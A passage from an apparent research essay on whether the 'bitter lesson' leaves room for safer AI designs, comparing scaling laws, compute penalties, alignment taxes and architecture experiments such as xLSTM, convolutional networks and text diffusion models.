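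*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) shows how far this went in a later count of topics at the same conference. Through 2022 the most common topics were specific to vision, such as detecting objects in three dimensions. From 2023 papers on models that combine vision with language rose very steeply, to roughly 70 in 2025. Papers on neural radiance fields declined after 2023 as a newer method, 3D Gaussian splatting, emerged, but that change had little to do with the bitter lesson. Both methods reconstruct a scene by fitting a model to photographs, and Sutton's essay gives no basis for choosing between them.

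### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people consider large language models the best confirmation of the bitter lesson so far. Earlier language programs relied on linguistic rules, whereas GPT-3 and its successors use a generic network with vast amounts of data and computation. According to Econlib, the performance of these models has improved more reliably with scale than with clever design.

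Sutton thinks language models resemble the approaches that lost. He told Patel that they scale with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet". Until then, he said, the models improve as developers add more human knowledge, and this "feels good", as adding knowledge did in chess.

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, have called the coming period the "era of experience". Sutton expects language models to be overtaken by systems that sense their surroundings, act and receive rewards for as long as they run. Such a system learns to predict events, such as the results of its own actions, and can correct itself by checking each prediction against what happens next. A language model predicts what a person would say, and Sutton objects that it does not adjust when something unexpected happens. In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that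 language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They allowed an enormous increase in scale, but he thinks their dependence on human text will eventually hold them back.

Patel defended starting from a language model and adding experience by pointing out that developers had already used rewards to train models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because one can work out the consequences of an assumption by computation alone, whereas one has to observe the consequences of an action in the physical world.

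Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether synthetic data, which programs generate, could remove the limit. Sutton called relying on it "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that people must still decide which synthetic data are good. When Huang pointed out that several companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator. Brooks made much the same complaint about training data in 2019, though he was arguing against Sutton.

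Karpathy doubts that a purely experience-based alternative exists. He rejects the two examples its supporters usually offer, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero played Go, a simple, closed game without the complications of the real world. Evolution must have supplied much of what looks like learning in animals, since a zebra can run within minutes of its birth. Karpathy calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing. He suspects that developers could gradually make language models more like animals, though he says he holds his views with "double digit percent uncertainty".

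Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity about whose knowledge counts. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the ICLR Blogposts essay behind Rogers's slides, points out that Sutton wrote in 2019 about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not the knowledge of the people who produce its training data. A program can generate as many games of Go as the available computation allows, but people have to write text. The essay argues that scaling has therefore made language technology more dependent on human knowledge. Developers even choose training data to improve scores on particular benchmarks, which the essay likens to the old practice of writing language patterns by hand.

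Patel makes a similar observation about later stages of training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or create financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job.

Language models follow the bitter lesson if it warns only against relying on the builders' own knowledge. If it also warns against relying on the human knowledge in training data, they may be the next approach to be overtaken. The outcome wouldn't settle which reading is right. Sutton has said that if systems that learn from experience overtake language models, it will be another instance of the lesson. If language models stay ahead, their admirers will credit scale and claim the same. Because the lesson fits both outcomes, we can't use it to predict which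 will happen. That depends on how soon human data run out and how well experience can replace them, and the history of computer chess can't settle either question.

So the bitter lesson alone is not enough to predict which paradigm will win. This undermines the strong version of the argument for adapting, in which only one paradigm can win. It does not undermine the medium version, because Sutton and Karpathy both expect the winning paradigm to use a great deal of computation.

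### A hand-designed reward at two scales

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how human design loses its value as a system grows. The researchers trained two language models to solve mathematics problems, one with 104 billion parameters and the other with a trillion. Both had already learned from large amounts of text, but neither received human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. Each model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the larger model scored 89% after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one scored 72% after 5,200.

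Tang and colleagues found that the smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to set out its work in clear steps and check itself. The trillion-parameter model did both without that reward. This is the third step of Sutton's pattern on a small scale, because a piece of human design that helped one system was redundant in a bigger one. But it is a single comparison, and because of the cost, Tang and colleagues ran their controlled tests of individual design choices only on the smaller model.

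The researchers also kept plenty of human design in the trillion-parameter model. They rewarded answers for following a fixed format, because with a looser one the smaller model had added endless garbled text after its answers. Early in training, they penalised the larger model for drifting too far from a recent saved version of itself, because the smaller model's training had collapsed without such a penalty. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the original model learned from a selection of the shortest correct solutions that its trained version had produced. None of these choices builds in a method for solving equations, so they are the kind of human ingenuity that Sutton accepts.

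The text the models first learned from also contained human knowledge. The larger model sometimes wrote that it was having a "brain fart", a phrase Tang and colleagues suspect it picked up from internet forums. They add that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical ideas missing from that text. Methods other than scale could also raise the score. When Tang's team trained the 104-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, it reached 86% on the same AIME problems.

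The redundant reward was for clear, self-checking reasoning, which safety researchers also want. At a trillion parameters, the model reasoned this way without the reward, probably because clear steps and checking help a model reach the right answer. A safety property that doesn't help with that, such as admitting to a shortcut, would be less likely to appear without a reward, and developers might have to design for it at every scale.

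### How the cases were chosen

Sutton picked his four cases because they are prominent, and they are prominent partly because one side won so clearly. To estimate how often general methods beat human knowledge, one would need a list of contests drawn up before the results were known, and it would have to include general methods that used a lot of computation and still failed. Sutton offers no such list, and it would be hard to put together now, because people forget failures. *First Tragedy, then Parse* notes that many lasting careers in language research began in areas that nobody remembers.

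The four cases also amount to fewer than four independent tests of the lesson. Go programmers already had the example of chess, and deep learning transformed speech, vision and Go within a few years of each other, using many of the same techniques. In each case, researchers also agreed that success meant winning games, recognising words or labelling pictures correctly. A method that gave up a little accuracy to be easier to check would have counted as worse.

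None of the historical cases compares two methods that scale equally well but differ in safety. The chess programs that lost relied on built-in knowledge that did not improve with faster machines, and neither did hand-designed features in vision. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are closer to a fair comparison, since both used search and learning on a large scale, but nobody was choosing between them on grounds of safety. Sutton could be right about chess, Go, speech and vision, and we still wouldn't know whether a model that reasons in readable text will perform worse than one that reasons in vectors.

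## How large a disadvantage a safer method can carry

Developers could still choose a model that reasons in readable text even if it were slightly worse than its rival at every size. Their choice would depend largely on how the gap changes as both models grow. We can work out the main possibilities from a scaling law alone, before anyone runs an experiment.

### Constant and growing penalties

Write the *reducible loss*, the part of a model's loss that lies above the floor, as

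$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $a$ sets the height of the curve and $b$ its steepness. If a safer method and its rival share the same floor and the same $b$, the compute penalty $k$ is the same at every scale:

$$k = \left(\frac{a_{\text{safe}}}{a_{\text{rival}}}\right)^{1/b}$$

For example, if $b = 0.05$, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues fitted, and the safer method's loss is 5% higher at every budget, then $k = 1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$. The gap looks trivial on a graph of losses, but the developer would need about 2.7 times the computation to close it.

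The answer is very sensitive to $b$, so a difference in loss can't be converted into a compute penalty without knowing which curve the researchers fitted. Kaplan's curve has no floor, so all of the loss counts as reducible. Subtracting a floor makes the remaining curve steeper, and with $b = 0.15$, a reducible loss that is 5% higher would give a penalty of only 1.4. If instead the total loss is 5% higher and half of it is floor, the reducible loss is 10% higher and the penalty is about 1.9.

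Now suppose the safer method has a smaller exponent, and that the two methods have equal loss at some starting budget $C_0$. When the rival trains with $C$, the penalty is

$$k(C) = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{b_{\text{rival}}/b_{\text{safe}}\,-\,1}$$

which grows without limit. For a second illustration, let the exponents be 0.050 and 0.045. The penalty is then about 2.2 at 1,000 times the starting budget and about 4.6 at a million times.

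Researchers have mostly believed that changing the architecture alters $a$ but not the exponent $b$, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which nevertheless found changes to the transformer that improve the exponent. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) compared two designs whose exponents agreed to three digits. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains in language models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with computation. So a constant penalty may be more common, although the largest gaps between methods have come from penalties that grow with computation. A safer method that adds a restriction to a transformer seems more likely to keep the transformer's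 exponent than one that replaces the transformer, though only experiments can confirm that.

### From computation to months

A compute penalty also means a delay. *Effective computation* is the computation a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If it grows by a factor of $g$ every year, the safer method will reach the rival's present performance after $t$ years, when $g^t = k$. Therefore

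$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates both parts of $g$. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The second part is much less certain. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is that developers need about ten times less computation each year to reach the same capability, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Multiplying the two parts gives a $g$ of about 50, with a range of 10 to 250.

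Other estimates of the efficiency gain mostly fall in the same range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, but its estimates for different model families range from 1 to 50. The highest estimate, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly less computation is needed to reach a capability that has already been achieved.

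The delays below are in months, rounded. The column for $g = 5$ leaves out efficiency gains altogether.

| Compute penalty | $g = 5$ | $g = 10$ | $g = 50$ | $g = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4.6 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 34 | 24 | 14 | 10 |

A penalty of 2.7 therefore means a delay of about three months on Epoch's central figures, or seven months if efficiency doesn't improve. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, even a method that needs a hundred times as much computation is only about a year behind at $g = 50$.

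The actual disadvantage may be closer to the left of the table. Some of the measured efficiency gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale, and a safer method built on transformers already has that benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that progress can look unbounded or nonexistent depending on which algorithm it is compared with.

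The lag of Chinese models behind American ones provides a rough check on these numbers. It has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having about ten times less computation than the leaders. A tenfold penalty and a seven-month delay imply a $g$ of about 52, close to 50. But the same article includes a guess that Chinese developers narrow the gap severalfold by training on the outputs of leading models. If their real disadvantage is threefold, the same seven months imply a $g$ of only 6.6. The comparison supports a delay of months instead of years for penalties of this size, but it doesn't show which column to use.

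The growing penalty looks different in months. If effective computation grows steadily, the delay is

$$t = \left(\frac{b_{\text{rival}}}{b_{\text{safe}}} - 1\right)T$$

where $T$ is the number of years since the rival was at the starting budget. The growth rate has dropped out. With exponents of 0.050 and 0.045, the safer method falls a further 1.3 months behind every year. That is a real and permanent decline, but a developer might tolerate it for a decade. If the safer method's exponent were half its rival's, it would lose a full year every year, and no early lead would last long.

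Both formulas assume that the safer method gets the same efficiency gains as its rival. If engineers double the rival's efficiency every year with techniques that don't work for the safer method, a penalty of 2.7 grows to more than 20 in three years, even if the exponents are identical. Epoch's essay suggests that much of the recent gain has come from better data, which is encouraging mainly for safer methods that learn from the same kind of data.

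### When a short delay is decisive

With a constant penalty, the safer method eventually reaches every level of performance that its rival reaches, and the delay is a fixed number of months as long as $g$ stays the same. The chess programs that relied on expert knowledge were in a much worse position, because no affordable amount of computation would have let them catch up. A constant penalty eliminates a method only if developers or their customers are unwilling to wait or pay.

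*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, and a safer system can be competitive on one but not another. A lag of a few months can mean a noticeable difference in performance to customers choosing today. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best models with publicly available parameters have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, a gap in capability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

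Extra cost per query can be a larger disadvantage than delay. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring the performance lost to alignment by how much extra run-time computation would recover it. If a model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the alignment tax is 100%. The post argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch.

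A training penalty can also increase the computation needed to run the model. If a developer makes up a penalty of 2.7 by enlarging the model and its training data in equal proportion, the model must be about 1.6 times as large, because training computation is roughly proportional to model size times data. Each query will then take about 60% more computation. Training a smaller model on still more data would reduce the computation per query, but would need more training computation.

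The third danger is that AI speeds up AI research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it plausible that automated research will improve AI systems, which will then do more research. They expect this would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react, so AI may have to do more of the safety work itself. In such a period $g$ would rise, so a constant penalty would mean a shorter delay. But the penalty might not stay constant, because the developer with the better model would also have better automated research and could improve its own method faster than others improve theirs. Epoch AI describes the effect so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years. One early sign, from the listing *AI software progress*, is that contributors to OpenAI's Codex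 software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

Some uses of AI can tolerate far larger penalties. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would normally cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which a developer could afford. These systems don't have to win customers, so a method that would fail in a commercial chatbot might still be good enough for them.

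### How far to trust the curves

All these calculations need exponents and floors, which researchers estimate from models much smaller than the ones that matter. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used the standard procedure to fit a scaling law to each of four sets of training runs from earlier work. They then searched for other curves that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the largest training budget. The highest and lowest estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

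Careless fitting caused part of that range, but some of it would remain even with better fitting. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that came within 1% of the best possible fit and still differed by a factor of 75. A penalty of 2.7 would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty. Comparing two methods at a size that somebody has trained gives much firmer evidence, because it needs no extrapolation.

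Even a small uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast less certain the further it reaches beyond the data. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), this effect grows with the logarithm of the distance. The exponents in the second illustration differ by 10%, so measuring each to within 10% would not show whether the penalty was constant or growing.

Published error ranges can be misleading too. A DeepMind team published Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law, in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate one of its estimates and found that Chinchilla's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. Chinchilla's recommended ratio of data to model size has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating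 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it hardly changed when they recounted the models' parameters, even though the counts differed by up to 15%. But when they added the same number to every model's count, or subtracted it, the fitted exponent for model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or leaving out one fixed component can have a similar effect, so two teams could report different exponents for the same method.

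The floor is even harder to estimate. In an invented example, two methods share $b = 0.15$ and the same $a$, but the safer method's floor is higher by 0.05. When the rival's reducible loss is 1, the penalty is about 1.4. When that loss has fallen to 0.1, which takes nearly five million times as much computation, the penalty is about 100. Once it reaches 0.05, no amount of computation lets the safer method match its rival. Small experiments would easily miss this difference in floors.

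Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Putting them before the main operations worked better than putting them after at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predicted that putting them after would eventually do better if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one. The prediction about very large models therefore depended on an assumption that the data couldn't test.

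Loss may not measure anything a customer wants. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have about equal capabilities if they learned from the same data. This makes loss a reasonable way to compare two architectures, but not two paradigms that learn from different data. Aydin and colleagues propose making human values part of training from the start. This would change the data, so a developer would have to compare performance on tasks instead. That comparison is messier because as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale, according to a finding Lourie and colleagues cite.

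People's preferences among models can differ widely from what the models' loss at predicting text would suggest. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes tests in which people, on average, preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A scaling law for text prediction would not have predicted this.

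### What a developer would have to measure

The most useful measurement is the compute penalty at several widely separated model sizes. Small models make this practical. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one training run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million, so models between 4 million and 134 million parameters cover about a thousandfold range of compute. Over that range, exponents of 0.050 and 0.045 would raise the penalty from 1 to 2.2, which a careful study should be able to detect. The developer could then predict the penalty for a larger model and train that model to check.

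Both methods need equally thorough tuning of their training settings, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Poor tuning hurts small models most, so a poorly tuned method can look bad at small sizes and then appear to catch up at larger ones only because larger models are easier to tune.

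The developer would also need to compare the two methods on real tasks, find the running cost of each at equal performance, and test whether improvements made for the rival also help the safer method. It would also need to count the time spent on checks and further training before release. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that this kind of work took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. An extra three months would be the same delay as that caused by a compute penalty of 2.7 at $g = 50$.

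If the penalty stays near 2.7 across a thousandfold range, a safer method would be viable for a developer who can wait three to seven months and absorb the running cost, but it could still be ruled out for a company that loses customers over a 10% difference in price. To conclude that the method is hopeless for everyone, a developer would need comparisons at more than one size showing that the penalty keeps rising quickly after equal tuning, or that the method's performance levels off while its rival's continues to improve.

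## Experiments comparing architectures at equal compute

Several research groups have trained competing designs at a range of sizes and compared them at equal compute, nearly always to find out which was more efficient. In some comparisons one design's lead grew steadily with scale, but in others the gap between quite different designs stayed about the same, so comparably scalable methods exist. None of the researchers measured how easy the models were to check or control, so similar scaling means only that a developer could choose between the designs on other grounds.

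### LSTMs fell further and further behind

An LSTM's running memory has a fixed size, whereas a transformer can use attention to look back at the whole passage. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same web pages, in passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, which had more text before them. Kaplan's team plotted these results against parameters, not computation, so they don't show how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer.

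*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares how a modern transformer and an LSTM improve with more computation. It subtracts an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss to get the reducible loss, then fits exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With those exponents, this ratio grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation, and a developer who stayed with LSTMs would fall nearly five months further behind every year.

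The size of the gap at today's scale is much less certain. No model in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters. Each saw only 128 tokens at a time, which probably favored the LSTMs, since Kaplan's team found them weakest late in long passages. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives early transformers an advantage of about 350 times. But the researchers estimated all the progress since LSTMs at 3,360-fold, and that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way. They also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that thorough tuning might narrow the gap.

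Changes within the transformer family had far less effect on the scaling exponent. Replacing four parts of a modern transformer with older versions, including its method of tracking word order, lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Most single changes improved efficiency less than twofold.

The gains also overlapped. At small scale, all the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the gains from separate tests would have predicted 21.7 times. A developer who replaces several parts of a model for safety therefore can't calculate the total loss of efficiency by multiplying the losses from replacing each part alone.

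An advantage that grows with scale may look modest in small experiments. The researchers also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A safer design that does worse in small experiments could be one of these, although most designs that do worse there presumably aren't.

### A redesigned LSTM that keeps pace

Recurrent models, which read a text in order while updating a memory, can compete with transformers at scale, though those curves alone might suggest otherwise. xLSTM is a newer recurrent design that can process a whole passage in parallel during training, as a transformer does. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest run used about 30,000 times as much computation as the smallest,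 and xLSTM had the lower loss for the same computation across that whole range.

The curves for transformers and xLSTM are almost parallel. With 22 tokens of training data per parameter, the fitted exponents were 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM. With 110 tokens per parameter, they were 0.047 and 0.046. The transformer's exponent was slightly higher at all five ratios for which Beck's team fitted both designs. xLSTM's lead may therefore shrink very slowly as models grow, though differences this small could be noise.

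Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the passage's length. The computation for xLSTM's memory grows only in proportion to the length. This leaves more for the rest of the network, and the best xLSTM for a given amount of computation has more parameters than the best transformer. The advantage increases with longer passages and also applies when running the trained model. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM produced its first token in 30–50% less time than a transformer of the same size.

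Beck and colleagues developed xLSTM themselves and compared it with a plain transformer modelled on Llama 2, a 2023 design. They measured only loss and speed. A model with a fixed-size memory could have a good average loss and still be poor at, say, copying a phone number from far back in a long document.

Other designs avoid attention or use less of it. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size memory, and hybrids combine such layers with attention layers. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which designs whose compute grows in proportion to text length scaled about as well as transformers, and one by Poli and colleagues in which hybrids outperformed transformers. Transformers remain the dominant design, so modestly lower loss evidently isn't enough to change what most developers build.

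The history of recurrence shows the risk of reading too much into a growing gap between architectures. The LSTM fell behind because of particular features of its design, and later researchers changed some of them while keeping recurrence. That took years, though, and a safety researcher whose favoured method has a poor scaling exponent can't count on a similar fix.

### Convolution and attention in vision

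Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others. From about 2020 they increasingly replaced convolutional networks. A common explanation was that transformers have fewer built-in assumptions and so gain more from scale, which is the bitter lesson applied to architecture. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) disputes this. Its well-designed convolutional networks, first trained on a large collection of images, matched or outperformed similar-sized Swin transformers, a leading type of vision transformer, and ran slightly faster.

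Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested convolutional networks at a much larger scale in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained the networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and then trained them further on ImageNet. The network trained with the most compute labelled 90.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The team estimated that published vision transformers had reached 90.2% with 120,000 core hours and 90.3% with 130,000.

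The result is a near-tie, but the comparison is imprecise. Smith's team took the transformer results from other papers, whose models were trained on about 3 billion images, while the convolutional networks were trained on 4 billion. The convolutional networks were also optimised for TPU-v4 chips and did less well on other hardware. Accuracy distinguishes models poorly near the top of the scale. A larger vision transformer used an estimated 280,000 core hours to reach 90.45%, so a tenth of a point could correspond to about 1.4 times the computation. The results rule out a large disadvantage for convolution, but not a small one.

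The belief that vision transformers scale better than convolutional networks seems to have come partly from unequal effort. According to Smith and colleagues, many papers had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet from 2015. The strongest vision transformers had also been trained with far more compute than any convolutional network. This supports the reply about the order of development, because part of the apparent advantage of vision transformers came from the work people had put into them rather than from the method itself.

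Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered most among "sensibly designed" models, by which they mean networks flexible enough for the task and stable to train. On this reading, the lesson gives developers more freedom, because if the choice between two architectures hardly affects performance, a developer gives up little by choosing one for safety.

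### Writing text by filling in blanks

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A masked diffusion model learns to restore tokens hidden at random, and it writes by starting with a row of blanks and filling in several at a time. This makes it fast, and some openly available diffusion models reportedly produce text about 2.5 times as quickly as comparable standard models. But a widely quoted 2025 study found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation, which made them look impractical at scale.

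Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the 16x figure in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, using about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. With essentially the old scoring method, which averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, they found a compute penalty of 17.8x. In actual use, a diffusion model first fills in the blanks it is most confident about. When they scored the same models in that order, the penalty fell to 12.8x.

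Changes to the design reduced the compute penalty further. In block diffusion, the model writes text in blocks from left to right and fills in blanks only within the current block. Wang's team also tried dividing the network into an encoder, which reads the finished text, and a decoder, which fills in the new block, so that each training step takes less compute. The table gives each version's compute penalty against a word-by-word model when the diffusion model trains with $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

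| Tokens per block | Single network | Separate encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 12.8 | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

With a block size of one token, a diffusion model would write one token at a time, so smaller blocks remove much of the penalty only by making the model more like one that writes word by word. They also lose some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a 12.8-fold penalty means a delay of about eight months, and a 3.0-fold penalty means a little over three months.

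The gap is roughly constant. The word-by-word model's exponent was 0.0618, and the diffusion models' exponents ranged from 0.0624 to 0.0659. If these figures were exact, diffusion would be slowly catching up, and the penalty of 12.8 would fall to about 8 with a thousand times the computation. But changing only the scoring method moved the exponent of the model with that penalty from 0.0623 to 0.0659, so the apparent trend is too uncertain to rely on. Wang and colleagues avoid extrapolating, but they did check a budget three times larger than any used in the fit, and the gap between the encoder-decoder models and the word-by-word model remained.

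The comparison has some weaknesses. Wang's team used the 2025 study's peak learning rate for every design, but chose the best split between encoder and decoder separately for each size and budget. The largest compute budget in the fit was also small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that notable models in 2023 used about 130 times as much.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across three types of text diffusion. All three scaled much as word-by-word models do, but from a worse starting point. Wang and colleagues report that Sahoo's team measured a penalty of about 14 for masked diffusion, using a different variant of the transformer. Both teams found that masked diffusion, which writes by filling in blanks, takes much more compute to train, but neither found the kind of widening gap that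 ruled out LSTMs.

### Rankings that change with scale

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of more than ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. One design was the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search through possible layouts. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the smallest Evolved Transformer beat the smallest standard Transformer 57.1 to 56.9, and at the next size it led 66.2 to 65.3. It then fell behind. At the largest size it scored 78.3 to the standard Transformer's 81.5, despite using about 12% more computation for each pass through the network.

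This reversal complicates Olah's worry that automated search would beat human understanding in network design, because the search produced a layout that did better only at small sizes. Tay and colleagues list the Evolved Transformer among designs whose developers assumed that an improvement at one scale would carry over to others. A search at larger scale might have found something better, but it would have needed far more compute.

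Tay's team fitted a slope for each design to measure how quickly it improves as computation grows. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. Two designs that changed only one part of the transformer had slopes of 0.49 and 0.43, while designs that replaced attention with convolutions or simpler mixing operations had slopes of about 0.32. The Performer, which approximates attention using computation proportional to the passage's length, had a slope of 0.25. Going from its second-largest version to its largest reduced the loss by only about 3%, compared with about 8% for a standard transformer over the same step. Tay and colleagues advise caution before spending a lot of money on a design that drastically changes attention.

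A low slope in the 2022 results from Tay's team was not always a good reason to rule out an architecture. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts, had one of the lowest slopes, 0.23, but the team admit that they scaled up the largest version badly. Developers of leading models have since adopted the mixture-of-experts idea, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that it roughly doubles efficiency.

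All the designs also used training settings close to those of T5, a standard transformer, which probably put the more unusual ones at a disadvantage. xLSTM, whose compute is also proportional to input length, has since kept pace with transformers over a far larger range of compute, so the failure of one lower-compute substitute for attention does not mean that all of them fail.

Rankings can also change when data is scarce rather than computation. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ways of corrupting text during training, using models with 25 million to 570 million parameters. Masked diffusion hides tokens, whereas uniform diffusion replaces them with random ones, so the model must also identify which tokens are wrong. The methods performed about equally well when computation was the limit, but uniform diffusion scaled best when data was.

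The paper suggests that uniform diffusion might outscale word-by-word training because it imposes less structure on the problem. That would fit the bitter lesson well, but the suggestion relies on earlier studies of word-by-word models rather than matched runs. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which diffusion overtook word-by-word training when the models saw the same data repeatedly. One likely reason is that hiding different words each time gives the model a new prediction task from the same sentence. If high-quality text runs out within a few years, a developer with plenty of chips might accept using an amount of extra compute that looks prohibitive today.

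### What equal loss can hide

Tay's results also cast doubt on the assumption that models with equal loss on the same data are about equally capable. Three of the designs reached the same loss, 1.61:

| Design | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens without attention | 58.9 |

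Tay and colleagues point out that many SuperGLUE tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, which some designs without attention are poorly equipped to do. The MLP-Mixer would look comparably scalable on a graph of loss, but its SuperGLUE score rose by less than 4 points from its smallest version to its largest.

Loss can also make a design look worse than it is. When Sahoo and colleagues scaled several methods to 1.7 billion parameters, uniform diffusion had a worse loss than either word-by-word or masked diffusion models. After further training on worked examples, it beat both on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. A developer who dropped the design because of its loss could have missed a useful ability, though one test at one size doesn't establish that uniform diffusion is better at reasoning.

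*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why architectures might differ in ability. A person can fill in many squares of an easy Sudoku independently, but in a hard one each square depends on the one before, so extra helpers don't speed things up. Transformers and state-space models perform a fixed number of steps in a single pass, however long the problem is. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, these models would have to be impractically large to solve some problems that need a long chain of steps.

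Liu and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to diffusion models built on such networks, even if they refine their answer indefinitely. Recurrent networks can avoid the limit, and so can a transformer that writes out its reasoning, since each token it writes allows another step. These are worst-case results, and an approximate answer is often good enough. But a developer whose two designs had the same loss on ordinary text would still need to test them on long calculations and plans.

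### How different the tied designs are

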